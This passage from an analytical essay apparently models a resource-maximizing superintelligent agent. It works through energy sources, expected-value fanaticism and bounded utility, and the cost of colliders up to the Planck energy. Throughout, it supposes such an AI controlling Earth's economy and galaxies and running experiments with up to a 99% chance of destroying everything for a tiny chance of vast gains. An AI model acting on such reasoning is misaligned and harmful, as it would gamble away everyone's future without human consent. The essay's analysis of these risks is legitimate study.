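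They accept that waiting could help at a much later stage. Once the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature, T_R, the only difference left to use is the one between that matter and the background. If the background is at temperature *T*, the agent can erase at most

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits, where *C* is the amount of heat needed to warm the matter by one degree. For matter at 300 degrees above absolute zero, waiting for the background to cool from 2.7 to 10⁻⁸ degrees would increase *N* by a factor of nearly 300 million. An agent that used the difference continuously as the background cooled would gain almost nothing after its first round of erasures.

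Even then, the agent might prefer to trap some of the background radiation in a container and use it as another cold object. Bennett and colleagues also doubt that their simple model will hold in the distant future, when radiation is so thin that cooling takes an extremely long time.

Their reply removes the reason to leave the present universe unused, but it doesn't prove that the agent could never compute far more in a colder one. Any such bonus would come from waiting and good insulation, so it belongs in R. If the bonus depends on stored energy, it should multiply the energy from fusion, accretion and new processes equally, so the gain factor of a new process would stay the same.

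### From yields to gain factors

The choice of baseline can change the agent's decision. Suppose an experiment uses 0.1% of R and has a 1% chance of discovering how to convert matter completely into energy. If fusion were the best that known physics allowed, the gain factor would be 139 and the break-even risk about 58%. With the most efficient accretion as the baseline, the gain factor falls to 1.4 and the break-even risk to about 1.3%. If the agent can already use Hawking radiation or sphalerons, the discovery adds no energy, and the experiment is worthwhile only if a power plant that needs fewer resources would save more than the experiment uses.

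A young superintelligence wouldn't know which baseline was right, because nobody has built any of these power plants. It could learn a lot about accretion by studying natural black holes and building prototypes around them. If it did this before building a dangerous collider, it would avoid taking a large risk for something it could already achieve.

Among the energy sources with a plausible mechanism, the most valuable combination would convert both ordinary and dark matter completely into energy. This would yield about 16 times as much energy as accreting ordinary matter at 42% efficiency. The much larger gains in the table mostly come from engineering.

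| Improvement | Compared with | Gain factor | Does it need new laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing hydrogen in reactors | Collecting starlight | About 9 | No |
| Accretion at 42% | Hydrogen fusion | About 59 | No |
| Hawking radiation or sphalerons | Accretion at 42% | About 1.4 | No, but nobody has observed either |
| Launching probes at 99% of light speed | Launching them at 50% | About 35 | No |
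| Using the gas between galaxies | Using only the ordinary matter inside galaxies | About 13 | No |
| Computing at Landauer's limit | Present AI chips at room temperature | About 150,000 | No |
| Waiting for the coldest era | Computing now | Up to 10³⁰, disputed | No |
| Converting matter into strange matter | Hydrogen fusion | Up to about 13 | Probably not, but its stability is unknown |
| Monopoles or Q-balls | Hydrogen fusion | Up to 139 | Yes |
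| Monopoles or Q-balls | Accretion at 42% | Up to 1.4 | Yes |
| Monopoles or Q-balls | Hawking radiation or sphalerons | 0, apart from savings in time and cost | Yes |
| Using dark matter as fuel | Complete conversion of ordinary matter alone | Up to 5.6 | Yes, except through black holes |
| Complete conversion of ordinary and dark matter | Accretion of ordinary matter at 42% | Up to about 15 | Yes, except through black holes |
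| Using dark energy as fuel | Any use of matter | No known limit | Yes, and no safe mechanism is known |

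## Could a small chance of an extraordinary discovery outweigh everything else?

The energy sources with a plausible mechanism would multiply the agent's total by about 16 at most. A discovery that removed a physical limit could be worth far more. If the agent could outrun light or create energy from nothing, its gains would have no known limit. An agent with linear utility might therefore run a very dangerous experiment for a discovery that will almost certainly never happen.

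Physicists and computer scientists have studied several exploits of this kind closely enough to say what each would provide and why it probably doesn't exist.

### Searching faster than quantum mechanics allows

Many problems are hard because one good answer is hidden among an enormous number of bad ones. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one would provide a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

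A 1,000-bit answer has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. A quantum computer can search them in about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ steps, roughly the square root of that number, and no quantum method can do better without exploiting special structure in the problem. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would need about 10⁹² years to finish the search.

The obstacle is that quantum mechanics is linear. A quantum computer can hold every possible answer at once in a combined state called a superposition, but each part evolves as if the others weren't there. The part with the right answer can't stand out on its own, and a measurement reveals only one part at random.

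*Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems* (Abrams and Lloyd, 1998) shows that if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear, quantum computers could solve these problems in polynomial time. The paper's simplest method has three steps.

1. The computer puts all the possible answers into a superposition, checks them together and records the result in one extra quantum bit.
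2. It reverses the original preparation and measures everything except the extra bit. At least a quarter of the time, this leaves the extra bit in a state that depends only on how many answers are correct. With 1,000-bit answers, the states for "none" and "one" differ by about one part in 10³⁰¹.
3. It applies a nonlinear operation again and again. Ordinary quantum operations never change the angle between two states, but this one widens it exponentially. If the angle doubles each time, about 1,000 repetitions make the difference large enough to measure.

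The method needs extraordinary precision, because the third step magnifies errors as well. Abrams and Lloyd give a second method that they argue can tolerate small errors. Aaronson (2005) isn't convinced that it can, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, a survey of proposals for solving such problems by physical means. He points out that one of the second method's operations might also magnify errors exponentially, and that the standard ways of correcting quantum errors no longer work.

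There is also no sign that quantum mechanics is nonlinear. Abrams and Lloyd report that every known experiment agrees with linearity to high accuracy, and they think the theory is probably exactly linear. Most nonlinear versions would let people send messages faster than light.

A fast search method would help the agent find better designs for reactors, probes and computers, but it would not increase the energy in a star, and known physics would still limit what those designs could achieve. An agent that wants to perform as many operations as possible would gain little directly, because the method's advantage is that it needs fewer of them, but an agent that wants answers could gain enormously. Aaronson notes that such an agent could find the shortest efficient description of any set of data, such as a genome or a history of share prices, and perhaps use it to make predictions.

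### Computing with a time loop

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads back to its own past. Some solutions of general relativity contain them, but nobody has found one in nature. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991 that whatever enters such a loop must match what comes out of it. If probabilities are allowed, this avoids the paradox of a time traveller who kills his own grandfather. The traveller is born with probability 1/2, and so prevents his own birth with probability 1/2.

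*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) explains how a computer could use this rule. Suppose there are eight possible answers, numbered 0 to 7, and only 5 is correct. A machine inside the loop receives a number and checks it. If the number is correct, the machine sends it back unchanged. Otherwise, it adds one before sending it back, with 7 becoming 0. If 3 entered the loop, 4 would come out, which breaks Deutsch's rule. Only 5 is consistent, so the machine must receive 5, even though it never searched for it.

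Aaronson and Watrous prove that computers with access to a time loop could quickly solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n × n Go board. A computer can examine one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory, but the number of lines grows exponentially. PSPACE includes every problem in NP and, most experts believe, many harder ones.

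For such a problem, the loop carries a snapshot of a long calculation and one extra bit. The machine advances the snapshot by one step or, if the calculation has finished, sets the bit to the answer and resets the snapshot to the beginning. The loop is consistent only if it carries an equal mixture of every stage of the calculation, with the correct answer in the extra bit at each stage. The machine can therefore read the answer after one step. A quantum computer with a loop could do no more than an ordinary computer with a loop.

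This differs from running a computer for billions of years and sending the result back to the present, which would save time but still use all the energy the calculation requires.

The evidence against time loops is mostly indirect. Aaronson notes that they would permit faster-than-light signals and violate Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Physicists also lack a clear rule for what happens when only one of two entangled particles (particles that share a single quantum state) enters a loop.

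### Outrunning light and creating energy

Faster-than-light travel would let the agent go beyond Ord's limit on reachable galaxies. Reaching every galaxy in the observable universe would multiply its supply of matter by more than 20. Space probably continues beyond the part we can observe. A region 10,000 times as wide as the observable universe would contain about a trillion times as many galaxies.

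Relativity gives a strong reason to doubt that faster-than-light travel or communication is possible. If people on any two spaceships could exchange faster-than-light messages, they could arrange for a reply to arrive before the original message was sent, which would create the paradoxes of time travel. General relativity does allow spacetimes in which a ship outruns light by distorting the space around it. The best-known example, which Miguel Alcubierre described in 1994, requires negative energy in amounts that nobody knows how to produce.

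A failure of energy conservation could be even more useful. If some process created energy and the agent could repeat it, the agent could power its machines indefinitely and turn the surplus into matter. Nobody has seen such a process. In the late 1920s energy seemed to disappear in beta decay, and Niels Bohr suggested that it might not be conserved there. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying away the missing energy, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

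Aaronson counts the bans on faster-than-light signals and perpetual motion among the deepest principles in physics. Each time a proposed exception fails, physicists have more reason to trust the principle, especially if the exception nearly worked. Entangled particles, for example, give matching results at any distance, but nobody can use them to send a message.

He suggests that the difficulty of NP-complete problems might deserve the same status, because attempts to get around it keep failing for physical reasons. One proposal is to leave a computer running on Earth while its owner travels at nearly the speed of light, so that less time passes for the traveller. But to make a calculation seem a trillion times faster, a one-tonne ship would need the energy contained in a quadrillion kilograms of matter. Another proposal is a computer that takes one second over its first step, half a second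 over the next, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Within 150 steps, each step would have to be shorter than the Planck time, below which physicists doubt that durations mean anything.

If Aaronson is right, nonlinear quantum mechanics and closed timelike curves are both impossible. His argument is a reason to expect that such effects don't exist, but only an experiment can show that they don't. *Unconventional Quantum Computing Devices* similarly calls the computing power of nonlinear quantum mechanics "yet another strike against" the theory, but leaves the matter to experiment. An agent should therefore give these exploits a very low probability, but not zero, because it has no proof that they are impossible.

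### A one-in-a-billion chance

Suppose an experiment costs 0.1% of R and has a one-in-a-billion chance of multiplying the agent's total by a trillion. In the break-even formula, q = 10⁻⁹, g ≈ 10¹² and c = 0.001, so

(1 − c)(1 + qg) ≈ 0.999 × 1,001 ≈ 1,000.

The break-even risk is therefore about 99.9%. If the experiment had a 99% chance of destroying everything, an agent with linear utility would still run it, because the expected total would be about ten times R. The agent's chance of ending up better off would be one in 100 billion.

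An ordinary discovery hardly affects the calculation. A 1% chance of raising the total by half is worth 0.005R, while the small chance of an extraordinary discovery is worth 1,000R. Even if the extraordinary discovery were a thousand times less likely, that chance would still be worth 200 times as much as the ordinary one.

The blog post *introduction to expected value fanaticism* uses almost the same numbers in an example about a human choice. A potion will almost certainly kill you, but it has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a happy life lasting a trillion years. On average, people who drink it live another thousand years.

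The result is completely different with the bounded utility function used earlier, u(x) = x/(x + s).

| Utility | Highest acceptable risk if the experiment is free | Highest acceptable cost if it is safe, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Bounded, s = 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Bounded, s = 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million |
| Bounded, s = 0.01 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion |

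None of the agents with bounded utility would give up 0.1% of R, even for a perfectly safe experiment. But if *s* is a trillion, the agent can get only a trillionth of the way to the bound with known physics, and would accept a risk of about 99.8%.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, more than the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

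Early in the conversation, Pascal makes a sensible reply. He thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would repay ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times as much. The question is how quickly the probability falls as the promise grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a discovery with a gain factor of 1, and consider others with gain factors of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the probability falls to a quarter each time the gain doubles, the total expected gain is

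0.01 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.02.

If the probability only halves each time, every discovery on the list adds another 0.01, and the total has no limit.

Pascal can reply that the more a mugger promises, the less credible the promise is, because a mugger can easily exaggerate and has a reason to. This reply works less well when applied to physics. The evidence against faster-than-light travel is the same whether the space beyond our view contains 20 times as many galaxies or a trillion times as many. An agent that already gives such travel a small probability has no obvious reason to keep lowering it as its estimate of the universe's size goes up.

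### Is there a sensible policy?

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) argues that every policy for weighing small chances of enormous rewards has an unpleasant consequence. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night.

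A series of physics experiments could have the same form. If each one multiplied the agent's total by ten and carried a 0.1% risk of destroying everything, an agent with linear utility would never have a reason to stop.

Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond:

- A *reckless* policy gives up any certain benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A *timid* policy sometimes refuses to accept a slight increase in risk for any improvement in the reward, however large.
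- A *non-transitive* policy can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

Bounded utility avoids the recklessness of linear utility, but its timidity has drawbacks too. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the bound. They are offered a coin toss that gives them those years if they win and an hour of misery if they lose. They would refuse to exchange it for a toss that gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years if they win and an hour and one second of misery if they lose.

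An agent with bounded utility can also become preoccupied with unlikely possibilities. If it believes it is close to its maximum utility, almost the only way to raise its expected utility is to prepare for the small chance that it is mistaken. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips behaves like this. Such an agent will spend its resources on checks and safeguards instead of colliders, which is less dangerous.

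Another timid policy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that this makes tiny differences near the threshold far too important. It is also a poor way to make physics experiments safe. An agent that ignored chances below one in a million would ignore the chance of an extraordinary discovery, but also a one-in-two-million risk that an experiment would cause vacuum decay. If it ran two million such experiments for their ordinary benefits, it would have a 63% chance of destroying everything.

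Recklessness leads to a preoccupation with infinity. A reckless agent would give up any certain reward for a tiny chance of some much larger finite one. An infinite reward is better still, so the agent must also prefer any chance of infinite resources, however small, to any finite total.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless option, at least for moral choices. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria or on physics research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that might be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson argues that the donor should not trust the intuition that choosing the research is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint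 evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

He also argues that the alternatives are worse. If a gamble is worth taking, it should still be worth taking when all its stakes are multiplied by the same number. Bounded utility breaks this rule. It can also make a choice depend on things the choice doesn't affect. For example, if the value of the whole world is bounded, the right decision today might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

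The Egyptian example is less troubling for an agent that counts only the resources it controls, since ancient Egypt adds nothing to its total. But a similar problem could arise if the agent has sent probes to colonize galaxies it can no longer contact. If its utility is bounded, the risk it should accept at home depends on how well it thinks those probes have done.

None of this would persuade a machine to change its goal. Philosophers are asking how a person ought to weigh tiny probabilities, but an agent's linear utility already determines how it weighs them. The agent also wouldn't need to expect to succeed eventually. At odds of one in a billion, it would need about 700 million independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If each attempt carried a 0.1% risk of total loss, the agent would almost certainly be destroyed within the first few thousand. It would still accept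 each attempt because doing so raises the expected total.

### Do unknown disasters cancel unknown benefits?

For an agent with linear utility, unlikely disasters don't cancel equally unlikely benefits, so one response to Pascal's mugging, that the agent can ignore both, fails. The agent can lose at most R, by ending up with nothing, while the chance of an extraordinary discovery in the example above is worth 1,000R.

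The response becomes much stronger if the agent could make the extraordinary discovery in some other way. Total loss would then destroy that chance too. Suppose safe research has a one-in-10-million chance of producing the trillionfold gain, and the collider adds a further one-in-a-billion chance. Ignoring costs, the agent can expect about 100,001R from safe research alone. If it also runs the collider and survives, it can expect about 101,001R. The break-even risk is now

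1 − 100,001 / 101,001 ≈ 1%.

When the possible gain is large enough, its exact size drops out of the calculation, leaving approximately

r* ≈ q_c / (q_c + q_s),

where q_c is the chance of making the discovery with the collider and q_s is the chance of making it safely. If safe research offers 99 times as much hope as the collider, the agent should accept only about a 1% risk, whether the discovery would multiply its resources by a trillion or by a trillion trillion.

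This gives the agent a strong reason to do the safe research first, but doing so only postpones the gamble. If the safe research fails and leaves the collider's chance of success unchanged, an agent with linear utility would again accept a 99.9% risk.

### Would these discoveries need a collider?

An enormous possible gain is a reason to look for an exploit, but it doesn't show where to look. Other uses of the agent's resources also have a tiny chance of producing an extraordinary result, and a collider isn't the obvious place to start looking for most of the known candidate exploits.

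| Discovery | What it would provide | Main evidence against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear quantum mechanics | Fast solutions to NP-complete problems | Experiments agree with linearity | Precise measurements at low energies |
| Closed timelike curves | Fast solutions to PSPACE problems | None found, and they would allow paradoxical effects | Strong gravity, including black holes |
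| Faster-than-light travel | Galaxies that are now out of reach | Relativity, and the failure of every attempt to send a signal | Strong gravity and negative energy |
| Creation of energy | Power without fuel | Every well-tested process conserves energy | Precise measurements of many processes |

Aaronson's survey includes another candidate that would require searching the sky. The physicist Antony Valentini suggested that some matter left over from the Big Bang might not follow the usual rules for quantum probabilities. Anyone who found it could send faster-than-light signals and break quantum codes. Valentini also claimed that it would make NP-complete problems easy to solve, but Aaronson objects that Valentini's method requires impossibly precise measurements.

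The case for high energies is strongest where quantum mechanics and gravity both matter, because nobody knows what will replace known physics there. Aaronson reports the physicist John Preskill's suggestion that M-theory, a proposed theory of quantum gravity, might allow operations that would take an ordinary quantum computer exponentially long. But Aaronson thinks it is too early to say what a quantum-gravity computer could do, because it isn't clear what "time" means in many theories of quantum gravity.

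If the exploit appears only near the Planck energy, a moderately larger collider would be unlikely to find it. Even a collider that reached 100 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider would fall short by a factor of about nine trillion.

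## What would experiments at ever-higher energies cost?

The Large Hadron Collider fills a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long. CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, says the collider cost about 5 billion Swiss francs to build, or 6.5 billion including the laboratory's share of the detectors and computing. CERN saved money by reusing the tunnel of an earlier collider. In June 2026 it switched the machine off for an upgrade. From 2030 the collider should produce collisions at up to ten times the rate its designers originally planned.

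The Future Circular Collider, the proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, would need a new 91-kilometre tunnel and would come in two stages. The first would collide electrons with positrons at up to 365 billion eV to measure known particles more precisely. Only the second, a proton collider, would exceed the Large Hadron Collider's energy, reaching about 85 trillion eV per collision.

In May 2026 the CERN Council chose the first stage as its preferred next project, and CERN aims for a final decision by 2028 (CERN, 2026). It would cost 15.3 billion francs, several billion more than CERN's budget can cover, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026). Private donors have pledged a billion dollars. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that in late October CERN's director-general was still urging European governments to back the project,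 and that Germany, the largest contributor, had questioned whether it was affordable.

The proton stage could start in the mid-2070s. *Physics Briefing Book* (De Blas, Dunford and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost at 18.9 billion francs if it reuses the first stage's tunnel, or 28.4 billion if built on its own. Magnets account for about 10 billion. *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025) adds 200 million for dismantling the first stage but leaves out the detectors because their designs aren't detailed enough to price. The collider would use about 2.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, around 0.01% of what the world generates.

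An AI that controlled the Earth's economy could easily afford this. Human collider projects have often failed for political reasons, which wouldn't affect a singleton. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a 40-trillion-eV machine already under construction in Texas. Canelli (2026) argues in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that this project differed from the Large Hadron Collider in the willingness to finish it, not in the physics.

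### Why cost rises faster than energy

So far, the cost of colliders has not risen faster than their energy. The proton stage of the Future Circular Collider would have about six times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider and cost about six times as much, even though that cost includes a new tunnel and the comparison is not adjusted for inflation. Shiltsev (2023) reports in *Ultimate Colliders* that better magnets and accelerating equipment have greatly reduced the cost per unit of energy.

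A proton ring's energy depends on its size and the strength of its magnets:

E ≈ 0.3 × B × ρ,

where *E* is the energy of each beam in trillions of eV, *B* is the magnetic field in tesla and ρ is the radius of the curve in kilometres. The Large Hadron Collider's magnets produce 8.3 tesla and bend the beam with a radius of 2.8 kilometres, which gives about 7 trillion eV. By this formula, a ring twice as large with the same magnets would have twice the energy.

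But a collider also has to produce enough interesting events. The expected number is

N = σ × L,

where σ is the event's cross-section, the effective target area that one particle presents to another, and *L* is the integrated luminosity, which measures how many chances to collide the machine provides per unit of area over its whole run. Shiltsev gives the example of a process with a cross-section of 6 × 10⁻³⁹ square centimetres, which would occur about 1,200 times in a year at the Large Hadron Collider. The machine produces around 10¹⁶ collisions in that time, so only about one in ten trillion would be of the right kind.

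Many important cross-sections shrink as 1/E², so at ten times the energy, the agent needs about 100 times as many chances for particles to collide to see the same number of events. Each particle also carries ten times as much energy, so the beams use about 1,000 times as much energy in total. Focusing the beams more tightly doesn't avoid this, because ordinary collisions, which use up the beam, become more frequent by the same factor.

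A fixed power supply makes the problem worse. *High energy particle colliders* (2012) calculates that beyond about 100 trillion eV, a collider limited to 16 million watts per beam could not increase its luminosity with energy, and its luminosity might fall as 1/E². It could then study only events with unusually large cross-sections, such as the production of a new particle that forms very readily at one particular energy. Such a discovery would take far fewer resources than the general rule suggests, but the agent couldn't count on making one.

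### The energy needed for one Planck-scale event

The astronomer Brian Lacki worked out the energy bill for the most extreme case. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, asks whether astronomers could detect an alien civilization by the radiation from its particle colliders. He proposes curiosity about physics as a reason for such a civilization to build machines on an astronomical scale. His formula for the minimum energy is

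Υ ≳ n × κ × E × (σ_any / σ_natural),

where

- *n* is the number of interesting events,
- κ is the share of a particle's energy that it loses in a typical collision,
- *E* is the particle's energy,
- σ_any is the cross-section for a collision of any kind, and
- σ_natural is the cross-section for the interesting kind.

At the Planck energy, a proton carries about 2 billion joules, roughly what a car gets from a tank of petrol. The cross-section for any collision between two such protons is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, while the natural cross-section for Planck-scale physics is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵. If a typical collision takes a tenth of the proton's energy, one interesting event needs

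0.1 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) / (3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵) ≈ 10⁴⁹ joules.

This is 10⁵⁶ ergs, the unit Lacki uses, or the energy in the mass of about 70 Suns. Because σ_natural shrinks as 1/E², the total rises roughly as E³.

Even this is too low for a real proton collider, because the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its energy, and most collisions involve constituents with very little. Two protons with the Planck energy between them would almost never produce a Planck-energy collision between two constituents. Electrons and positrons have no smaller parts, but the minimum for a collider that uses them is still about 50 Suns, because they keep losing energy by creating pairs of other particles.

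Neutrinos interact so rarely that they lose far less energy to ordinary collisions than protons do. Lacki's minimum energy for colliding neutrinos with antineutrinos is 10³⁹ joules (10⁴⁶ ergs), which is a ten-billionth of the figure for protons and comparable to the energy in a tenth of the Moon's mass.

That figure is misleadingly low, because the formula counts only the energy that particles lose when they collide. Protons that miss each other can go round the ring again, but neutrinos have no electric charge, so magnets can't steer them back. Nearly all of them would fly off into space with their energy. The agent would also have to make the neutrinos by accelerating charged particles and letting them decay. By Lacki's figures, a charged pion with the Planck energy would travel about 70,000 light years before decaying, because time passes so slowly for a particle at that speed. Some heavier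 particles would decay within a light year.

The agent would also learn very little from one event. Lacki suggests that an experimenter might want thousands, which would take thousands of times as much energy. A proton collider that produced one Planck-scale event every million years would need about as much power as a billion Suns emit.

### How large would the accelerator be?

Beacham and Zimmermann (2021), in *A very high energy hadron collider on the Moon*, sketch a collider around the Moon's whole circumference, about 11,000 kilometres. With magnets of 20 tesla, more than twice the strength of those in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), it would reach 1.4 × 10¹⁶ eV per collision, which is a thousand times the energy of the LHC but nearly a trillion times less than the Planck energy.

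Much larger rings run into another problem, because charged particles give off radiation when they follow a curve. The energy a particle loses on each lap is proportional to

(E/m)⁴ / R,

where *m* is its mass and *R* is the ring's radius. At the same energy, an electron loses about ten trillion times as much as a proton. This is why electrons and positrons reached only 209 billion eV in the tunnel where protons now reach 13.6 trillion.

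Protons reach the same barrier at higher energies. If a particle can lose only a fixed share of its energy on each lap, the formula implies that its maximum energy grows as the cube root of the ring's radius, so reaching ten times the energy requires a ring 1,000 times as large. *Ultimate Limit of Future Colliders* (2022) puts the limit for protons at about 10¹⁶ eV for a radius of 10 kilometres. By the same rule, a ring with the radius of the observable universe would reach about 3.5 × 10²³ eV, roughly 1/35,000 of the Planck energy.

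A straight accelerator avoids the radiation that comes from bending the beam. The strongest accelerating fields in present machines are about 100 million volts per metre. At that strength, a proton would have to travel about 13,000 light years to reach the Planck energy. Experiments that accelerate particles with waves in plasma have reached about 10 billion volts per metre, which would reduce the distance to about 130 light years.

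Electric fields in empty space have a limit of about 10¹⁸ volts per metre, above which they lose their energy by creating electrons and positrons. *Colliders or Bust* (2022) calculates that a Planck-energy collider working close to this limit would be about 10 million kilometres across, and cites a 1990s study that described such a project as "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological society". *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) gives the same size and mentions speculative ways of exceeding the limit, such as a "quantum plasma accelerator".

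Nobody could build such a compact machine from ordinary materials. Lacki points out that atoms lose their shape in magnetic fields above about 100,000 tesla. An accelerator limited to fields of that strength would be several thousand times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Machine | Size | Collision energy (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | 27-kilometre ring | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
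| Future Circular Collider, proton stage | 91-kilometre ring | 8.5 × 10¹³ |
| Collider around the Moon | 11,000-kilometre ring | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Planck collider with the strongest possible electric field | About 10 million kilometres | 10²⁸ |
| Planck collider with the strongest magnetic field atoms can withstand | Several thousand times the Earth–Sun distance | 10²⁸ |
| Planck collider with fields like those in plasma experiments | More than 100 light years | 10²⁸ |

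The sizes calculated for the Planck colliders don't account for gravitational collapse. Electromagnetic fields contain energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. The energy of a field with strength *B* in a region of width *R* grows as B²R³, while the most energy the region can hold without collapsing grows only as *R*. The product B × R therefore has a maximum that doesn't depend on the size of the machine. The energy a particle can gain is proportional to B × R, so it also has a maximum, which Lacki gives as about 10²⁷ eV, or a twelfth of the Planck energy.

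This limit applies to a field that fills a roughly spherical region. Lacki suggests that a particle with a larger charge than the proton's might get past it, as might a field in a thin tube, though the tube could be unstable.

### Is the Planck energy unattainable?

Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, argue that the known laws of physics and the size of the universe together prevent anyone from giving a single elementary particle the Planck energy. The difficulty is concentrating the energy on one particle rather than obtaining it, since one tonne of matter moving at a few kilometres per second has more.

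They consider several kinds of accelerator and find an obstacle to each. Besides the limits from radiation and gravitational collapse, they calculate that light pressure could accelerate an electron to only about 2 × 10¹⁸ eV, even over a distance the size of the observable universe. Falling particles would reach a laboratory hanging just above a black hole with enormous energies, but any rope holding the laboratory there would break under its own weight.

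One design for a straight accelerator is a pipe about 100 light years long. Its walls would have to be about 1,000 kilometres from the beam, or the accelerated particle's electric field would create electrons and positrons in them and drain the particle's energy. The pipe would have a mass of about 20,000 Suns. Steering would be harder still, because the beam could not wobble by more than about a tenth of the width of an atom. The particle moves so close to the speed of light that a warning signal sent ahead of it would arrive at almost the same moment as the particle, leaving no time to correct its course.

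A possible way round these limits is to put the accelerator itself in motion. A particle that leaves a fast-moving machine in the forward direction has more energy relative to the ground than relative to the machine. Casher and Nussinov reject this because they calculate that accelerating a 100-kilogram laboratory until its time runs ten times slower than ours would take a rocket with an initial mass of 10¹⁷ Suns. That calculation appears to be wrong. For a rocket whose exhaust leaves at the speed of light, the standard relativistic equation gives

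initial mass / final mass = γ + √(γ² − 1) ≈ 20,

where γ = 10 is the factor by which time slows. The rocket would need an initial mass of about two tonnes.

Lacki replies to them with evidence from astronomy. Their argument requires that large amounts of matter can't move at nearly the speed of light, but gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely powerful explosions in distant galaxies, seem to throw out matter with γ between 100 and 1,000. From our point of view, the motion of such a flow would multiply the energy of a particle accelerated inside it by a similar factor. He concludes that the Planck energy is allowed in principle but extremely difficult to reach.

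This refutes the claim of a general prohibition, but it doesn't provide a working design. Lacki cites an estimate that a narrow jet would need γ above a million to produce Planck-energy particles, at least 1,000 times more than in the bursts. The agent would also need two such beams, because a Planck-energy proton hitting a stationary one would give a collision energy of only about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV. Most of the proton's energy would go into the forward motion of the debris.

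### Cost as a share of the agent's resources

An agent might also be interested in energies well below the Planck energy. Some theories predict that the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces become one force at around 10¹⁶ GeV, or 10²⁵ eV. This is 1/1,220 of the Planck energy. By the cube rule, the minimum energy for one event in a proton collider is

10⁴⁹ × (1/1,220)³ ≈ 5.5 × 10³⁹ joules.

The Sun produces about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so a single event would take about 450,000 years of its entire output. The same calculation at other energies shows how quickly this requirement grows.

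| Collision energy (eV) | Minimum energy for one event |
|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹⁶ (the Moon collider) | About two days of the Large Hadron Collider's electricity |
| 10²³ | Five and a half months of the Sun's output |
| 10²⁵ | 450,000 years of the Sun's output |
| 1.2 × 10²⁸ (the Planck energy) | 820 trillion years of the Sun's output |

These figures leave out the energy needed to build the machine, cool it and replace what its beams radiate away. Building the Moon collider would take far more energy than its collisions would use. An AI confined to the solar system could probably build and run that collider and perhaps several larger ones, but not a useful experiment at 10²⁵ eV. Sending Armstrong and Sandberg's probes to every reachable galaxy would also be a much better use of the energy. The probes would need at most six hours of the Sun's output, so a resource maximizer should send them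 long before it has collected enough energy for a single event.

Once it controls a galaxy, the same experiment becomes cheap. The stars of the Milky Way have a total mass of about 60 billion Suns. A Planck-scale event that uses the energy in 70 solar masses would therefore cost

70 / 60,000,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one part in a billion. An agent that can't convert matter completely into energy would have to use more fuel.

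| Energy source | Fuel for one event (solar masses) | Share of the Milky Way's stars for one event | Share for 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete conversion | 70 | 1 in 860 million | 1 in 860,000 |
| Black hole accretion at 42% | 170 | 1 in 360 million | 1 in 360,000 |
| Hydrogen fusion | 10,000 | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 6,000 |

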